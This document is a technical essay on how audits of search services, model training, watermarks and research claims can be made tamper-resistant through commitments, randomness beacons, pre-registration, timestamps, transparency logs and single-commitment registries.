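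The simplest remedy is to leave the timestamp out of the noise formula. An account that repeated a query would then get the same noisy answer and learn nothing new. The provider would have only one possible set of noise values for each query, although it could still grind seeds for queries it can predict.

To prevent both, the customer's software could send a random number with each query. The formula would use this number instead of the timestamp, and the receipt would repeat it so the customer could check it. The provider cannot predict the numbers when it chooses its seed, and customers cannot control the noise because they don't know the seed. With either remedy, the formula should also include the index version if documents can change during the window. Otherwise, an attacker could repeat a query after a change and compare two answers with identical noise.

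A running count of all queries would be a worse substitute for the timestamp. Kroll and colleagues warn that a decision-maker that knows the coming random values can "shop" for them by changing the order in which it handles cases. A search service that received two queries at almost the same moment could likewise swap their order.

### Letting both sides contribute

The customer's random number is an application of an old idea, which Biswas and Cormode trace to Manuel Blum's protocol for flipping a coin over the telephone. Suppose a provider and a verifier want a fair coin flip, and neither trusts the other:

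1. The provider picks 0 or 1 and publishes a salted commitment to it.
2. The verifier picks 0 or 1 and announces it.
3. The provider opens its commitment. The coin is heads if the two numbers are equal and tails if they differ.

The commitment is binding, so the provider can't change its number after hearing the verifier's, and hiding, so the verifier can't adapt its number to the provider's. The coin is fair as long as one of them picks its number at random. Biswas and Cormode use a version for any number of parties, in which each party commits to a large number, all of them open their commitments, and the sum decides the result.

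The provider knows the result after the second step and can then refuse to open its commitment. If the parties start again, a provider that wants heads gets it with probability 3/4 when one refusal is permitted and 7/8 when two are. Biswas and Cormode's protocol stops if anyone fails to respond, which prevents this bias but leaves the parties without a result. In an audit, the verifier can count a refusal as a failure or make the provider forfeit a deposit. Either penalty works if it is worse for the provider than an unfavourable result and the provider cannot secretly start again under another name.

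Biswas and Cormode turn such public coins into secret noise. The organiser of the poll commits to a list of secret bits and proves in zero knowledge that each is 0 or 1. The parties then flip a public coin for every bit, and the organiser must reverse the bit if the coin lands heads. The noise is the sum of the resulting bits. The organiser cannot control the noise because it committed to its bits before the flips. The original bits stay secret, so nobody else knows the noise. By their formula, a count with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta$ of one in a million needs about 1,450 bits.

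Burnat's seed could be made in a similar way. The provider would commit to a secret share $s_P$, and the verifier would then publish a random share $s_V$. The noise formula would use both:

$$z_q=\mathrm{DGS}\big(H(s_P\,\|\,s_V\,\|\,\mathrm{rec}_q);\,\sigma\big).$$

This adds only 32 bytes to the hash input. It stops the provider from grinding, because the provider doesn't know $s_V$ when it commits. It does not protect against a guessable $s_P$, since $s_V$ is public, and it does not stop the provider from choosing timestamps. The provider never opens its share, so it can't withdraw by refusing to open it. However, it could compute the noise for the queries it expects and withdraw from the audit before the window opens.

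Sun and colleagues repeat the exchange for every answer. The participant commits to the answer and a random share, the server sends its own share, and the participant returns the noisy answer with a proof. Each commitment then allows only one valid noisy answer. The participant can still withhold it after seeing it, which Sun and colleagues call selective dropout.

The harm dropout can do depends on the type of noise. In three of the four survey methods that Sun and colleagues analyse, dishonest participants who can only drop out can cause less error than those who can send anything, by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of answer categories. In the fourth, the restriction does not reduce the error. Preventing dropout altogether requires hiding the noisy answer from the participant through encryption. Verity, an earlier system that did this, took more than 20 minutes of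 computation on each side for a single yes-or-no answer, while Sun and colleagues' protocol took less than half a second per participant.

A search provider could return an error message to make the customer try again with a new random number. To get a document into the results when it has only a 0.5% chance of appearing, the provider would have to send about 200 error messages on average, which any customer would notice, but it would need only one or two to avoid a result that comes up half the time. The ledger should therefore record failed queries too.

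### Beacons and the choice of what to inspect

A randomness beacon can replace the verifier in these protocols by supplying $s_V$. It publishes a new random value at regular intervals, with a timestamp and digital signature, so that anyone can later look up which value appeared when. When Kroll and colleagues wrote in 2016, the beacon run by the US standards agency NIST produced new values every few minutes from quantum measurements in a laboratory. A beacon's output cannot serve as a noise seed on its own, because everyone could compute the noise.

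For a sampling seed, it doesn't matter that the value is public. In *OVIG*, a customer pays a provider to train a model, and a committee repeats randomly chosen segments of the training to check the provider's work. The provider first posts Merkle roots of the final model and of the saved training states, $R_{\mathrm{model}}$ and $R_{\mathrm{state}}$. The seed that selects the segments is

$$\rho_{\mathrm{aud}}=H\big(\text{"audit"}\,\|\,R_{\mathrm{model}}\,\|\,R_{\mathrm{state}}\,\|\,\rho_{\mathrm{post}}\big),$$

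where $\rho_{\mathrm{post}}$ is a beacon output, or the hash of a blockchain's block, that becomes available only after the provider has posted the roots. Anyone can recompute the seed and confirm that the committee inspected the right segments.

Suppose the training has 50 segments, the provider cheated in 25 of them, and the committee inspects five and recognises any cheating in those five. The provider then has a 2.5% chance of escaping. If the formula left out $\rho_{\mathrm{post}}$, the provider could keep changing an insignificant digit in a saved state, computing the new root, and checking which segments the seed selected. It would need about 40 attempts on average to find a root whose seed selects only honest segments. The committee would not notice the change, because it has to tolerate small numerical differences. Including $\rho_{\mathrm{post}}$ in the formula prevents these repeated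 attempts, so the provider has only a single 2.5% chance of escaping.

The formula does not specify which block or beacon output to use. Anyone who could choose afterwards could wait for a convenient one, so the rules should name it in advance, for instance as the first output at least ten minutes after the provider posts its roots. A block hash has the same weakness as the telephone coin flip, because whoever produces the block sees the hash first and can discard the block, forfeiting the reward for producing it.

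*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents a protocol for proving how a provider trained and audited a hidden model. The protocol also relies on a public source of timestamped random bits, but can do without it if one assumes that a hash function behaves like a perfectly random function. In general, though, a seed computed only from a provider's own commitments is safe only if the provider cannot feasibly try many commitments.

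A beacon also requires trust in its operator, who may learn the values early or choose them. Kroll and colleagues report that some people distrusted NIST's beacon because the US National Security Agency had very likely put a back door into a random number generator that NIST had standardised. Physical draws can be rigged too. Someone can weight the dice, or put some of the ping-pong balls in a freezer and pick out the cold ones. A physical draw can also be biased without any tampering, as happened in the US draft lottery of 1969, which selected men for military service by birthday. The chance of being selected turned out to depend on the month of birth.

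Mixing random values from several contributors, as Kroll and colleagues proposed for the visa lottery, keeps the seed unpredictable if at least one contributor is honest. This works only if nobody can choose a value after seeing all the others, so the contributors should commit to their values before any are revealed.

Burnat's audit also needs a sampling seed. Checking every proof takes too long for a busy service, so the verifier can check about 1,400 randomly chosen records. Burnat does not say how the verifier draws them. If the verifier picks them privately after the window closes, the provider cannot predict the choice, but the public cannot tell whether a verifier friendly to the provider avoided the bad records. Deriving the seed from a hash of the final ledger root and a later beacon output would let the public check the selection.

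### Seeds taken from an earlier hash

Some researchers use the hash of an existing document instead of a beacon. In *TypedCSIP*, Liu and Tan (2026) tested a new way of training models to recognise conflicts between Chinese laws. They registered their plan with the Open Science Framework, a public archive that timestamps each entry. To guard against a lucky choice of training seeds, they started a random number generator with 8607bca5, the first eight hexadecimal digits of the hash of an earlier registration, and used it to produce 18 seeds and 12 spares.

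This rules out choosing seeds after seeing the results of the registered experiment. Anyone can run the published code on the earlier file's hash and get the same 30 numbers. Liu and Tan also fixed the number of seeds at 18 and ruled out adding more if the result fell just short.

But the derivation rule appears only in the new registration, dated 15 May 2026, and the earlier file was registered on 14 May, so the hash was already known when Liu and Tan wrote the rule. A researcher in that position could try different rules and keep one that gave good seeds. A SHA-256 hash has 64 hexadecimal digits, which contain 57 runs of eight consecutive digits. If each set of seeds had an independent 5% chance of making a useless method pass, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 95%.

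To find the lucky set, the researcher would have to train with all 57 sets, a total of 1,026 seeds, running both the new method and the baseline once on each seed. Nothing in the paper suggests that Liu and Tan did this, and they would have had little time for it in the single day between the registrations.

The choice of seeds may still have mattered. An earlier version of the method narrowly failed the first registered test, which used nine seeds. On the 18 new seeds, the same version beat the baseline by an average of 1.137 percentage points, well above the required 0.8. The redesigned version, which Liu and Tan had registered, passed with 0.916. But an average over twice as many seeds is more precise, so the earlier version's better result doesn't show that the new seeds were unusually favorable.

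Liu and Tan disclose that they tried again with a redesigned method after the first failure. They had more freedom in that decision, and no rule for choosing seeds can correct for it.

Publishing the rule for deriving the seed in the first registration would have only partly solved the problem, because an author can change a file's hash by adding a space and so can try many versions before registering one. An author can't select a seed this way if the rule uses a future beacon output, such as the first one after noon on the day following registration.

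## Committing to the policy parameters

A provider that has fixed its embedder, index and seed can still improve its result by changing the definition of a pass. To prevent this, Burnat's provider also commits to the audit's policy before the window opens:

$$C_{\mathrm{policy}}=H(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{acc}}\,\|\,\delta_{\mathrm{acc}}\,\|\,\sigma\,\|\,k_{\max}\,\|\,\delta_{\mathrm{policy}}\,\|\,W).$$

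- $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{acc}}$ and $\delta_{\mathrm{acc}}$ limit what a single account can learn over the whole window.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- $k_{\max}$, the coalition cap, is the largest group of colluding accounts that the leakage bound covers.
- $\delta_{\mathrm{policy}}$, the joint delta, is the small failure probability that the policy allows for the coalition as a whole.
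- $W$ is the audit window, with its opening and closing times.

All these values are public, so a signed and dated list would bind the provider as well as the hash does.

### From the policy to the leakage bound

If every check succeeds, the verifier computes the bound from the policy. The bound's leading term grows with the square root of the number of accounts, because colluders can average out some of the noise. Burnat derives this by treating $k$ accounts that send $n$ queries each as one analyst who sends $kn$ queries.

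The deltas simply add up. Each account's guarantee may fail with probability $\delta_{\mathrm{acc}}$, so the coalition uses up $k_{\max}\delta_{\mathrm{acc}}$ of the joint delta. The remainder, $\delta_{\mathrm{comp}}=\delta_{\mathrm{policy}}-k_{\max}\delta_{\mathrm{acc}}$, covers the risk that the pooled answers happen to reveal unusually much. The bound is

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{audit}}=\sqrt{k_{\max}}\;\varepsilon_{\mathrm{acc}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_{\mathrm{comp}})}{\ln(1/\delta_{\mathrm{acc}})}}\;+\;\text{a residual of at most}\;\frac{k_{\max}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{acc}}^2}{\ln(1/\delta_{\mathrm{acc}})}.$$

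The joint delta must exceed $k_{\max}\delta_{\mathrm{acc}}$ because the logarithm is defined only when the remainder is positive. The theorem behind the bound makes the slightly stronger assumption that the remainder is at least $\delta_{\mathrm{acc}}$.

Suppose the per-account $\varepsilon$ is 1, the per-account $\delta$ is one in a million, and the cap is 10. The coalition uses up a $\delta$ of 1 in 100,000, and the smallest joint $\delta$ that the theorem covers is therefore 1.1 in 100,000. The remainder is one in a million, so the two logarithms cancel and the leading term is $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$. The table shows how the result changes with the policy when the service, its noise and its users stay the same.

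| Coalition cap | Joint delta | Leading term | With the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 in 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.1 in 100,000 | 3.16 | 3.89 |
| 10 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.89 | 3.61 |
| 50 | 5.1 in 100,000 | 7.07 | 10.69 |

Without the commitment, a provider could fit the cap to the detector's result and could also pick a larger joint delta to advertise 2.89 instead of 3.16. The commitment prevents both, but the provider can still declare an unrealistically low cap from the start.

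Burnat also corrects an accounting mistake that would make the bound look better. Putting the joint delta of 1.1 in 100,000 into the formula without subtracting the accounts' share would give a leading term of 2.87, but the true joint delta would then be 2.1 in 100,000, almost twice the declared value.

Burnat's headline figures of 3.16 and 7.07 leave out the residual. At a cap of 10 the residual is about 0.72, which raises the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ from about 24 to 49. The residual grows in proportion to the number of accounts and exceeds the leading term above a cap of about 190.

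The paper calls the bound "operationally meaningful" only where $\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is at most 1. With a per-account $\varepsilon$ of 1, that condition holds only for a single account, so both headline figures lie outside it. The bound still holds there but gives little protection. An attacker who starts with even odds can be right at most 73% of the time when $\varepsilon$ is 1, but up to 96% when it is 3.16. To keep the leading term at 1 for ten accounts, the provider would have to lower the per-account $\varepsilon$ to 0.32, which takes about three times as much noise.

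### What the formula for the policy leaves out

The reported figure also depends on the accounting method, which $C_{\mathrm{policy}}$ doesn't specify. Burnat gives the formula above but writes that the audit software reports a value from Rényi accounting, a more exact way to add up the leakage from many noisy answers. This method cuts the residual to a quarter, and the paper's version of it gives 3.34 for the cap of 10.

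That version assumes noise with a standard deviation of about 526, but the noise formula for the main experiment gives about 3,600. At the higher level, Rényi accounting gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.47 for ten accounts together, less than the $\varepsilon$ of 1 that the provider promises for one. Two verifiers could therefore correctly report 3.89 and 0.47 for the same service, because each figure is an upper limit.

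*Pre-registered empirical privacy for DP model releases* proposes settling this in advance for models trained with differential privacy. The model's publisher would sign a receipt that names the accounting method, the software library and its version, and defines which datasets count as neighbours, meaning that they differ by one record.

That definition matters in a RAG audit too. Burnat counts two indexes as neighbours if they differ by the replacement of one document, and assumes that a replacement changes a score by at most 1. But scores run from −1 to 1, so a replacement can change a score by up to 2. The leading term doubles in that worst case, although ordinary text embedders rarely produce scores far below zero.

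The rate limit, the number of queries an account may send during the window, is part of the policy in Burnat's description of the system but is missing from $C_{\mathrm{policy}}$. The noise in the main experiment protects an account's first 10,000 queries. If the provider let each account send 40,000, the per-account $\varepsilon$ would roughly double, and the leading term for ten accounts would rise from 3.16 to about 6.3, but the verifier would still report 3.16. To catch this, the verifier would have to count each account's queries in the ledger, which isn't one of its listed checks, and work out the limit from $\sigma$.

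Fixing the window in advance stops the provider from closing it early, just before a suspicious group of accounts grows past the cap. But the policy does not limit the number of consecutive windows, and every account gets a new privacy budget in each. If a coalition attacks the same documents in four consecutive windows, its joint leakage doubles, while the bound reported in each audit stays the same. A provider that uses short windows so it can update its index therefore gives patient attackers more chances.

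### The settings of the collusion detector

At the end of the window, the provider runs a detector on the queries in the ledger. The detector groups queries that are identical or whose vectors have a similarity above a threshold $\theta$. If a group contains queries from two or more accounts within a time span $\tau$, those accounts are a candidate coalition. The audit fails if the largest candidate coalition exceeds the cap.

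The provider proves in zero knowledge that it ran the detector correctly with the stated settings. Burnat writes that $C_{\mathrm{policy}}$ binds these settings, but the printed formula includes neither $\theta$ nor $\tau$.

Suppose twelve accounts collude and their queries have similarities of about 0.85. With a threshold of 0.80, the detector finds a group of twelve, which exceeds the cap of 10, so the audit fails. With a threshold of 0.90, it finds nothing, and the audit passes with the bound for ten accounts. The provider's proof is valid in both cases. If the colluders take turns, the provider can also make the audit pass by shortening $\tau$.

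Burnat chose the threshold in a small simulation with 30 accounts, 100 queries per account and vectors of 32 numbers. To measure false alarms, the simulation gave every account queries that pointed in random directions. To measure detection, it replaced 2, 5, 10 or 20 of the accounts with colluders, who followed one of three patterns:

- They all sent the same query.
- They sent copies of one query with small random changes.
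- They drew their queries from a set of five paraphrases.

Burnat tried sixteen thresholds from 0.20 to 0.95, with 200 trials for each combination, and picked the lowest threshold that kept false alarms to 5% or less. Up to about 0.70, the detector raised a false alarm every time. The false-alarm rate fell to 59.5% at 0.75 and 4.0% at 0.80, the chosen threshold. At that threshold, the detector also found every coalition and its exact size in all 2,400 trials with colluders.

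In trials with only innocent accounts, a 0.05 difference in the threshold thus changes the false alarm rate between 59.5% and 4.0%. However, the simulation counted any group of two or more accounts as a false alarm, while an audit with a cap of 10 fails only if the group has at least eleven, so 59.5% is not the rate at which honest providers would fail. The 4.0% comes from eight of 200 trials, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

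The threshold is also unlikely to suit a real service. Ten times as many accounts make about a hundred times as many pairs of queries. If each pair is about as likely to match as in the simulation, 300 accounts with random queries would set off a false alarm over 98% of the time. Real queries also aren't random, and two employees who both type "parental leave policy" form a group at any threshold.

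Text embedders can also give quite different texts similar vectors. In the trial on a million web passages, the scores of the two passages Burnat compared differed by only 0.133. If the attackers' query was the first passage itself, as in a smaller trial with the same embedder, their similarity was about 0.87, above the threshold.

A provider would therefore need to recalibrate the detector on its own traffic. It could do this honestly by using queries from an earlier window and then adding $\theta$, $\tau$ and the grouping method to $C_{\mathrm{policy}}$. If it recalibrated on the audited queries, it could raise the threshold until the largest group fit under the cap and describe the change as reducing false alarms. Even a threshold fixed in advance won't catch colluders who vary their queries enough.

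### Stopping rules and failed runs

Audits also depend on decisions that don't appear in any privacy formula, such as when to stop, which records to leave out and how to count a crashed run. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest list of such decisions to fix in advance. Its Discovery Certification Protocol tests whether an AI research agent needed its experiments to reach a result. Auditors give fresh copies of the agent the same starting information but withhold the experimental measurements, then count how many copies reach the same score.

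Before the original run, the claimant registers the task, model, tools, budgets, baseline, validity rules, selection and stopping procedures, and statistical analysis. In the main audits, the result passes this test only if none of 96 fresh attempts succeeds. If $n$ attempts all fail, the auditor can say with confidence $1-\alpha$ that the true success rate is at most

$$1-\alpha^{1/n}.$$

The registered limit is 5% and the registered $\alpha$ is 0.01. With 96 failures the formula gives 4.7%, which passes. An auditor who stopped after 60 failures would get 7.4%, which exceeds the limit, but could lower it to 4.9% by switching to an $\alpha$ of 0.05. Each choice looks reasonable on its own, so the claimant has to register both the number of attempts and $\alpha$.

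Restarting is another way to get around a stopping rule. If 1% of fresh attempts would succeed, an audit of 96 attempts has a 38% chance of seeing no success. A claimant who could discard failed audits and restart would have a 76% chance of getting an audit with no successes within three tries. Therefore, under the protocol, every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed error allowance, even if it fails or is left unfinished.

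The log also records every attempt, including timeouts, invalid outputs and infrastructure failures. The rules have to specify how to count these, because the choice favours one side. An agent that crashes cannot reach the target score, so counting crashes as ordinary failures helps the claimant. In a RAG audit, the provider might want to leave out its own monitoring accounts or queries that returned an error. Burnat's policy has no rule for either, and each exclusion could shrink the largest group the detector finds.

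The same questions arise when whoever runs the test wants a positive result. Li and Shen (2025), in *Robust and Hard-to-Remove GNN Watermarking via Topological Invariant Perception*, describe a test that lets a model's owner check whether someone has copied the model. The owner trains the model to give 128 particular yes-or-no responses to secret inputs, which form the key. If a suspect model matches at least 94 of them, the owner treats it as a copy. Under the paper's assumptions, an unrelated model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of matching that many.

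Li and Shen fixed the key, the method of reading the responses and the threshold before they tried to remove the watermark. After one attack, which deleted half of the model's weights and retrained the rest, the average match was 93, which would have passed if the threshold had been one lower. They warn that an owner who searches over keys or thresholds after seeing the suspect model needs a stricter test, and that an owner who tried a million keys would have no guarantee.

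An owner could prove it had not searched by publishing a salted commitment to the key, the reading method and the threshold before releasing the model. Li and Shen also require the owner to record an interface failure, rather than zero matches, if the suspect model no longer offers the output the test needs. Recording zero matches would wrongly count in the suspect's favour.

### Scoring code and amendments

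When Ning and colleagues change a plan after work has started, they record when they made the change and keep the original verdict beside the revised one. Each audit can return a "Core" verdict on whether fresh agents could match the score without new measurements, and an "Evidence" verdict on whether truthful measurements improved the agents' results.

| Audit | Change | Timing | Original verdicts | Revised verdicts |
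|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | A timeout counts as a failed attempt | After the start, before scoring of the stage it affected | Core passed, Evidence inconclusive | The same |
| SQLite-Web | Corrected an error in the checking program | After data collection | Core passed, Evidence inconclusive | Both passed |
| Dry Bean | An extra file no longer invalidates an attempt | After scoring of the fresh attempts | Core inconclusive, Evidence not evaluated | Both passed, exploratory only |

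In the Dry Bean audit, one of the 96 agents had saved an extra file in a reserved folder. The file held only a public identifier, so the stricter rule probably rejected a sound audit. Ning and colleagues still label the revised passes exploratory, because they changed the rule after seeing scores.

The researchers reran the corrected program on all 120 saved runs in the affected comparison. They treat the SQLite-Web result as a full pass because the registered rule stayed the same and only the program that applied it was wrong. That is defensible, but the correction came after the data and turned an inconclusive verdict into a pass, so readers have to accept that the first program had misapplied the rule. A commitment to the scoring code would show which program the researchers had registered and what they later changed. No independent authority countersigned any of these audits.

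Lu and colleagues logged far more changes in their study of how scoring rules alter the rankings of AI models. They froze and hashed their plan at 14:59 on 3 October 2026, opened the log of changes two minutes later, and eventually recorded 147 amendments, each with a timestamp and a verification record. They may have kept unusually honest records, or their plan may not have been ready. A reader can tell which only by checking what each amendment changed and when.

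One choice the researchers made after the freeze was an equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as equivalent. They needed one to show that a ranking averaged over several scoring rules agrees with human judgments about as well as the best single rule does, but the frozen plan didn't include it. With a margin of 0.05, the result for German-to-English translation passed or failed depending on how they calculated the confidence interval. They adopted 0.10, with which it passed every time. They disclose this and label the margin exploratory. They also tested it on translations from another year and in the opposite direction, where the result again passed at 0.10 but failed at 0.05.

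Some of the data predated the freeze on the analysis. One of the three main comparisons used model predictions that already existed, and another included three training runs from about two weeks before the freeze. Lu and colleagues therefore call these tests "confirmatory in discipline rather than prospectively registered".

The plan was also ambiguous about the third comparison. One clause specified a statistic calculated over 15 random seeds, but another section named a different measure as primary. The researchers tested the second measure on three training runs, two of which gave +0.031 and the third −0.017. They downgraded the result to preliminary. The hash could not resolve this ambiguity or show whether "105" meant a cap of 1 or of 10.

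Burnat's protocol has no procedure for amendments, so a provider that finds a mistake in its policy halfway through the window must either keep the mistake or start again. The protocol could instead let the provider publish a second commitment that contains the first one's hash, the new values and the reason for the change. The verifier would then report a verdict under each policy. If the provider had raised the detector's threshold from 0.75 to 0.80, a customer could see whether the audit would have passed without the change.

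## Proving when a commitment was made and that there was only one

Burnat's audit first checks that the provider published all five commitments before the window opened, but Burnat doesn't say how the verifier can know this. A hash doesn't show when it was computed. Suppose the detector finds a group of eight accounts. After the window closes, the provider could compute a commitment to a policy with a cap of eight and claim that it is a month old.

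A trustworthy date doesn't prove that there was only one commitment. Before the window opens, the provider could get dates for fifty policy hashes, one for each cap from 1 to 50, and keep them all private. Once the detector reports eight, the provider could reveal only the hash for a cap of eight, which has a genuine date. If the embedder, index, seed and policy are hashed separately, preparing two versions of each would let the provider assemble 16 different audits. Putting all four hashes in one signed message would prevent this mixing, but the provider could still prepare several such messages.

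If only the verifier needs convincing, the provider can send it the commitments before the data is revealed. But a customer who reads the verdict later has to trust that the verifier didn't accept a late or substituted commitment, so convincing outsiders requires a record that neither the provider nor the verifier controls.

### Registries and timestamps

The Open Science Framework (OSF), where Liu and Tan registered their plan, stores any revision as a new record with its own timestamp and leaves the old one in place. Readers can therefore tell which analyses were added later, such as the two that Liu and Tan described in an addendum archived after they had seen the main result.

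Readers have to trust OSF to report the dates correctly and keep the files unchanged. If OSF showed two readers different versions of a file, they would need an independent copy of the original file's hash to tell which version was the original. Liu and Tan's paper prints only the first eight digits of that hash, and a single computer can find another file with the same eight digits in about four billion attempts.

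A registry also doesn't limit how many plans a researcher can register. Liu and Tan disclosed their earlier, failed plan, but if they had registered ten plans in unrelated projects and cited only one, a reader would have had to search for the other nine.

A time-stamping authority can date a document without seeing it. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the standard procedure. The provider sends the authority a hash of the document, and the authority returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a serial number. Anyone with the authority's public key can check the token later.

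The time on a token has a margin of error. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better for time-stamping services. If the margin is one second, a token dated half a second before the window opens doesn't prove that the provider was on time.

The verifier has to trust the authority's clock and its signing key. Anyone who steals the key can sign tokens with any past date, and Adams and colleagues warn that every token signed with that key becomes suspect. To address this, they suggest that the authority keep a record of all the tokens it has issued, or that the user get tokens from two authorities.

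Timestamps don't prove that a provider made only one commitment. The standard forbids the timestamping authority from naming the requester in the token, so if a provider timestamps fifty commitments, each with a different cap, nothing links the tokens to each other or to the provider. The provider can show one customer the token for a cap of eight and another the token for a cap of twenty. Both tokens are valid, and the customers have no shared record where they could find each other's token.

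### Public append-only logs

A public log supplies that common record. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify one for the certificates browsers use to recognise websites, and note that the method suits any kind of data. The log's operator adds each entry to a Merkle tree and regularly signs the new root. When someone submits an entry, the operator immediately returns a signed timestamp. This is only a promise to include the entry within a set time, so an auditor should wait for proof that the entry is in the tree.

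The operator also has to prove that it has only added entries and never changed old ones. Suppose a log grows from four entries to seven. A reader who saved the old root, $k$, asks for a consistency proof and receives a single hash, $l$, which covers the three new entries. The reader computes $H(k,l)$ and compares it with the new root. If the operator had changed one of the first four entries, the two would not match. For a log of a million entries, such a proof needs at most 21 hashes.

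If a verifier saves the log's root just before the audit window opens, any commitment that is provably in the tree with that root existed by then, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the operator's clock.

If a provider made fifty policy commitments, they would appear in the log as fifty entries, and a monitor (anyone who reads all the new entries) could count them. This only works if the entries carry the provider's name. The log would also need a rule for whose signature makes a commitment valid, or the provider could submit the extra commitments through third parties.

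The operator can still cheat by keeping two trees. It could show the verifier a tree with a cap of eight and customers a tree with a cap of twenty, and supply valid consistency proofs for each. Laurie and colleagues therefore say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. If two readers compare signed roots and find different ones for the same number of entries, they have proof of the fraud. The operator can't repair the split later, because no consistency proof can connect the two trees. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft design for logs of messaging keys, describes such a fork as permanent and easy to detect. But readers can detect it only if they compare what they have seen, and Laurie and colleagues don't define a method for this.

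Witnesses are independent servers that compare a log's roots on behalf of its readers. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the log's operator sends each witness every new root, with a consistency proof from the last root that witness signed. The witness signs the new root, together with the time, only if the proof is correct. It refuses if it has already signed a different root for the same number of entries.

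One witness's signature is weak evidence that there is no split view. In a mailing-list discussion, developers at Sigsum (2022), a logging project, point out that it shows only that nobody has presented a split to that witness. Readers can instead require signatures from a quorum of witnesses, which the specification *tlog cosignature* gives as the defence against split views. If readers require signatures from seven of ten witnesses, any two groups of seven share at least four members, so an operator would need at least four dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting trees signed.

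transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* explains that witnesses don't read the entries. They would therefore sign a log with fifty policies from one provider as readily as a log with one, so someone still has to monitor the log. An operator could also hide the latest entries from monitors by showing them an old root, a problem that the witness protocol lists as unsolved. The infrastructure is also young, with staging witnesses already running and a production witness still in preparation, according to transparency.dev.

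### Registration with several servers

Karamuk and colleagues' protocol, which they call NoCherry, replaces the single log with several registration servers that don't communicate with each other. The committer is the data holder, who later reveals a random sample of, say, a secret benchmark to support claims about the whole. An audit has six steps:

1. The data holder hashes each item, then hashes the result again with a separate 32-byte salt.
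2. It lists the salted hashes together with the sampling rate, a name for the audit and the number of the current beacon round, known as the anchor. It then signs the list. The hash of the signed content, $h_c$, identifies the commitment.
3. It sends the list to all the servers at once. Each server checks the signature, notes the time of arrival, and accepts or rejects the commitment.
4. Two rounds after the anchor, the beacon publishes the value that determines the sample.
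5. Each server returns a signed receipt with the commitment, the arrival time, the beacon value and the selected items.
6. The data holder reveals the selected items and their salts. The verifier checks the signatures, recomputes the selection, and hashes the revealed items. A selected item that the data holder doesn't reveal counts as a failure.

To select a fixed number of items, the servers compute a seed from the beacon value $\rho$ and the commitment,

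$$\text{seed}=\mathrm{HMAC}_\rho(\text{tag}\,\|\,h_c),$$

and use it to shuffle the list. HMAC is a hash function with a key, and the tag is a fixed label. At a rate of 10%, the first 100 of 1,000 shuffled items form the sample. Anyone with the receipt can repeat the shuffle without contacting a server.

The anchor ensures that all the servers use the same beacon value. The beacon publishes a value every three seconds. If the anchor round is at 12:00:00, the selecting round is at 12:00:06, and servers accept the commitment from 11:59:59 to 12:00:05. The second between 12:00:05 and the selecting round allows for inaccurate clocks. A server must reject a later commitment because it is not allowed to switch to another round. The data holder therefore has between two and five seconds to reach every server, depending on when in the anchor round it signs.

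Karamuk and colleagues first tested what happens without an anchor, when each server uses the next beacon value after the commitment arrives. They ran three servers and staggered the arrivals by up to three seconds. The servers used different beacon rounds in 211 of 420 trials. In 208 of those, they selected different samples, so a data holder could have shown whichever sample it preferred.

With the anchor, they ran 630 trials, each with one submission to each of the three servers. All 807 accepted submissions used the correct round, and no two accepting servers ever disagreed. Most of the other submissions failed because the researchers had deliberately sent them late:

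| Source of the anchor | When sent | Trials | Submissions accepted | Trials accepted by all three servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round listed by a public relay | At once | 70 | 147 of 210 | 39 |
| The relay's round or the round by the client's own clock, whichever was later | At once | 140 | 406 of 420 | 126 |
| Latest round listed by a public relay | 1–6 seconds later | 420 | 254 of 1,260 | Not reported |

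The agreement is expected because the rule allows each server only one round. Karamuk and colleagues present the trials as a check of the software. The acceptance rates are more informative. Public relays often listed an old round as the latest, which left the data holder too little time. When the client used its own clock, failures occurred only when the arrivals were at least 2.5 seconds apart. But all three servers ran on a local test system, so the trials provide little evidence about the effects of internet delays or clocks that drift apart.

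The protocol takes little computation. On a laptop, committing to 100,000 items took 0.2 seconds and signing the list took 0.085 seconds, not counting the initial hashing of the data, which took 25 seconds for 10 gibibytes. A verifier needed 0.12 seconds to check a receipt and 0.32 seconds to check the reveal of 10,000 items. The data holder usually waited about four seconds for its receipts, and most of that time was spent waiting for the beacon.

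### Drawing again until the sample looks good

The anchor fixes the sample for each commitment, but a data holder can make many commitments. Suppose 10 of its 1,000 items are bad and the audit samples 100. With $n$ items, $k$ of them bad, and a sample of $m$, the chance that the sample misses every bad item is

$$\binom{n-k}{m}\Big/\binom{n}{m}\approx 0.35 .$$

This is close to $0.9^{10}$, because each bad item has a 90% chance of staying out of the sample.

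The data holder can reorder the list or change one salt to get a new $h_c$ and therefore a new, independent sample. If it registers five versions and shows only the best, it fails only if all five samples contain a bad item, so its chance of escaping is $1-0.65^5\approx0.88$. Eleven versions raise it to 99%. All of them can carry the same anchor, so the extra attempts take no extra time.

Widespread flaws are harder to hide, but only slightly so for someone who can automate the attempts. With 50 bad items, the chance of escaping detection is 0.45% with one draw, 2.2% with five, and 50% with about 150.

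Hidden attempts also make penalties less effective. If the audit samples a tenth of the items, it catches a single bad item 10% of the time. A data holder who cares only about the average outcome will be honest if the penalty is at least nine times the gain from cheating. With five hidden attempts, the audit catches the item only if all five samples include it, which happens once in 100,000 cases, so the penalty would have to be at least 99,999 times the gain.

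### One commitment per name

Karamuk and colleagues prevent repeated draws by having each server register only one commitment under a given name. A name consists of the data holder's public key, a label for the series of audits, and a sequence number. The server refuses any other commitment under that name, even after it has deleted the first from its storage. Before the audit, the verifier fixes the name and a list of required servers, and it demands a receipt from every server on the list. If at least one of these servers is honest, only one commitment can have all the receipts.

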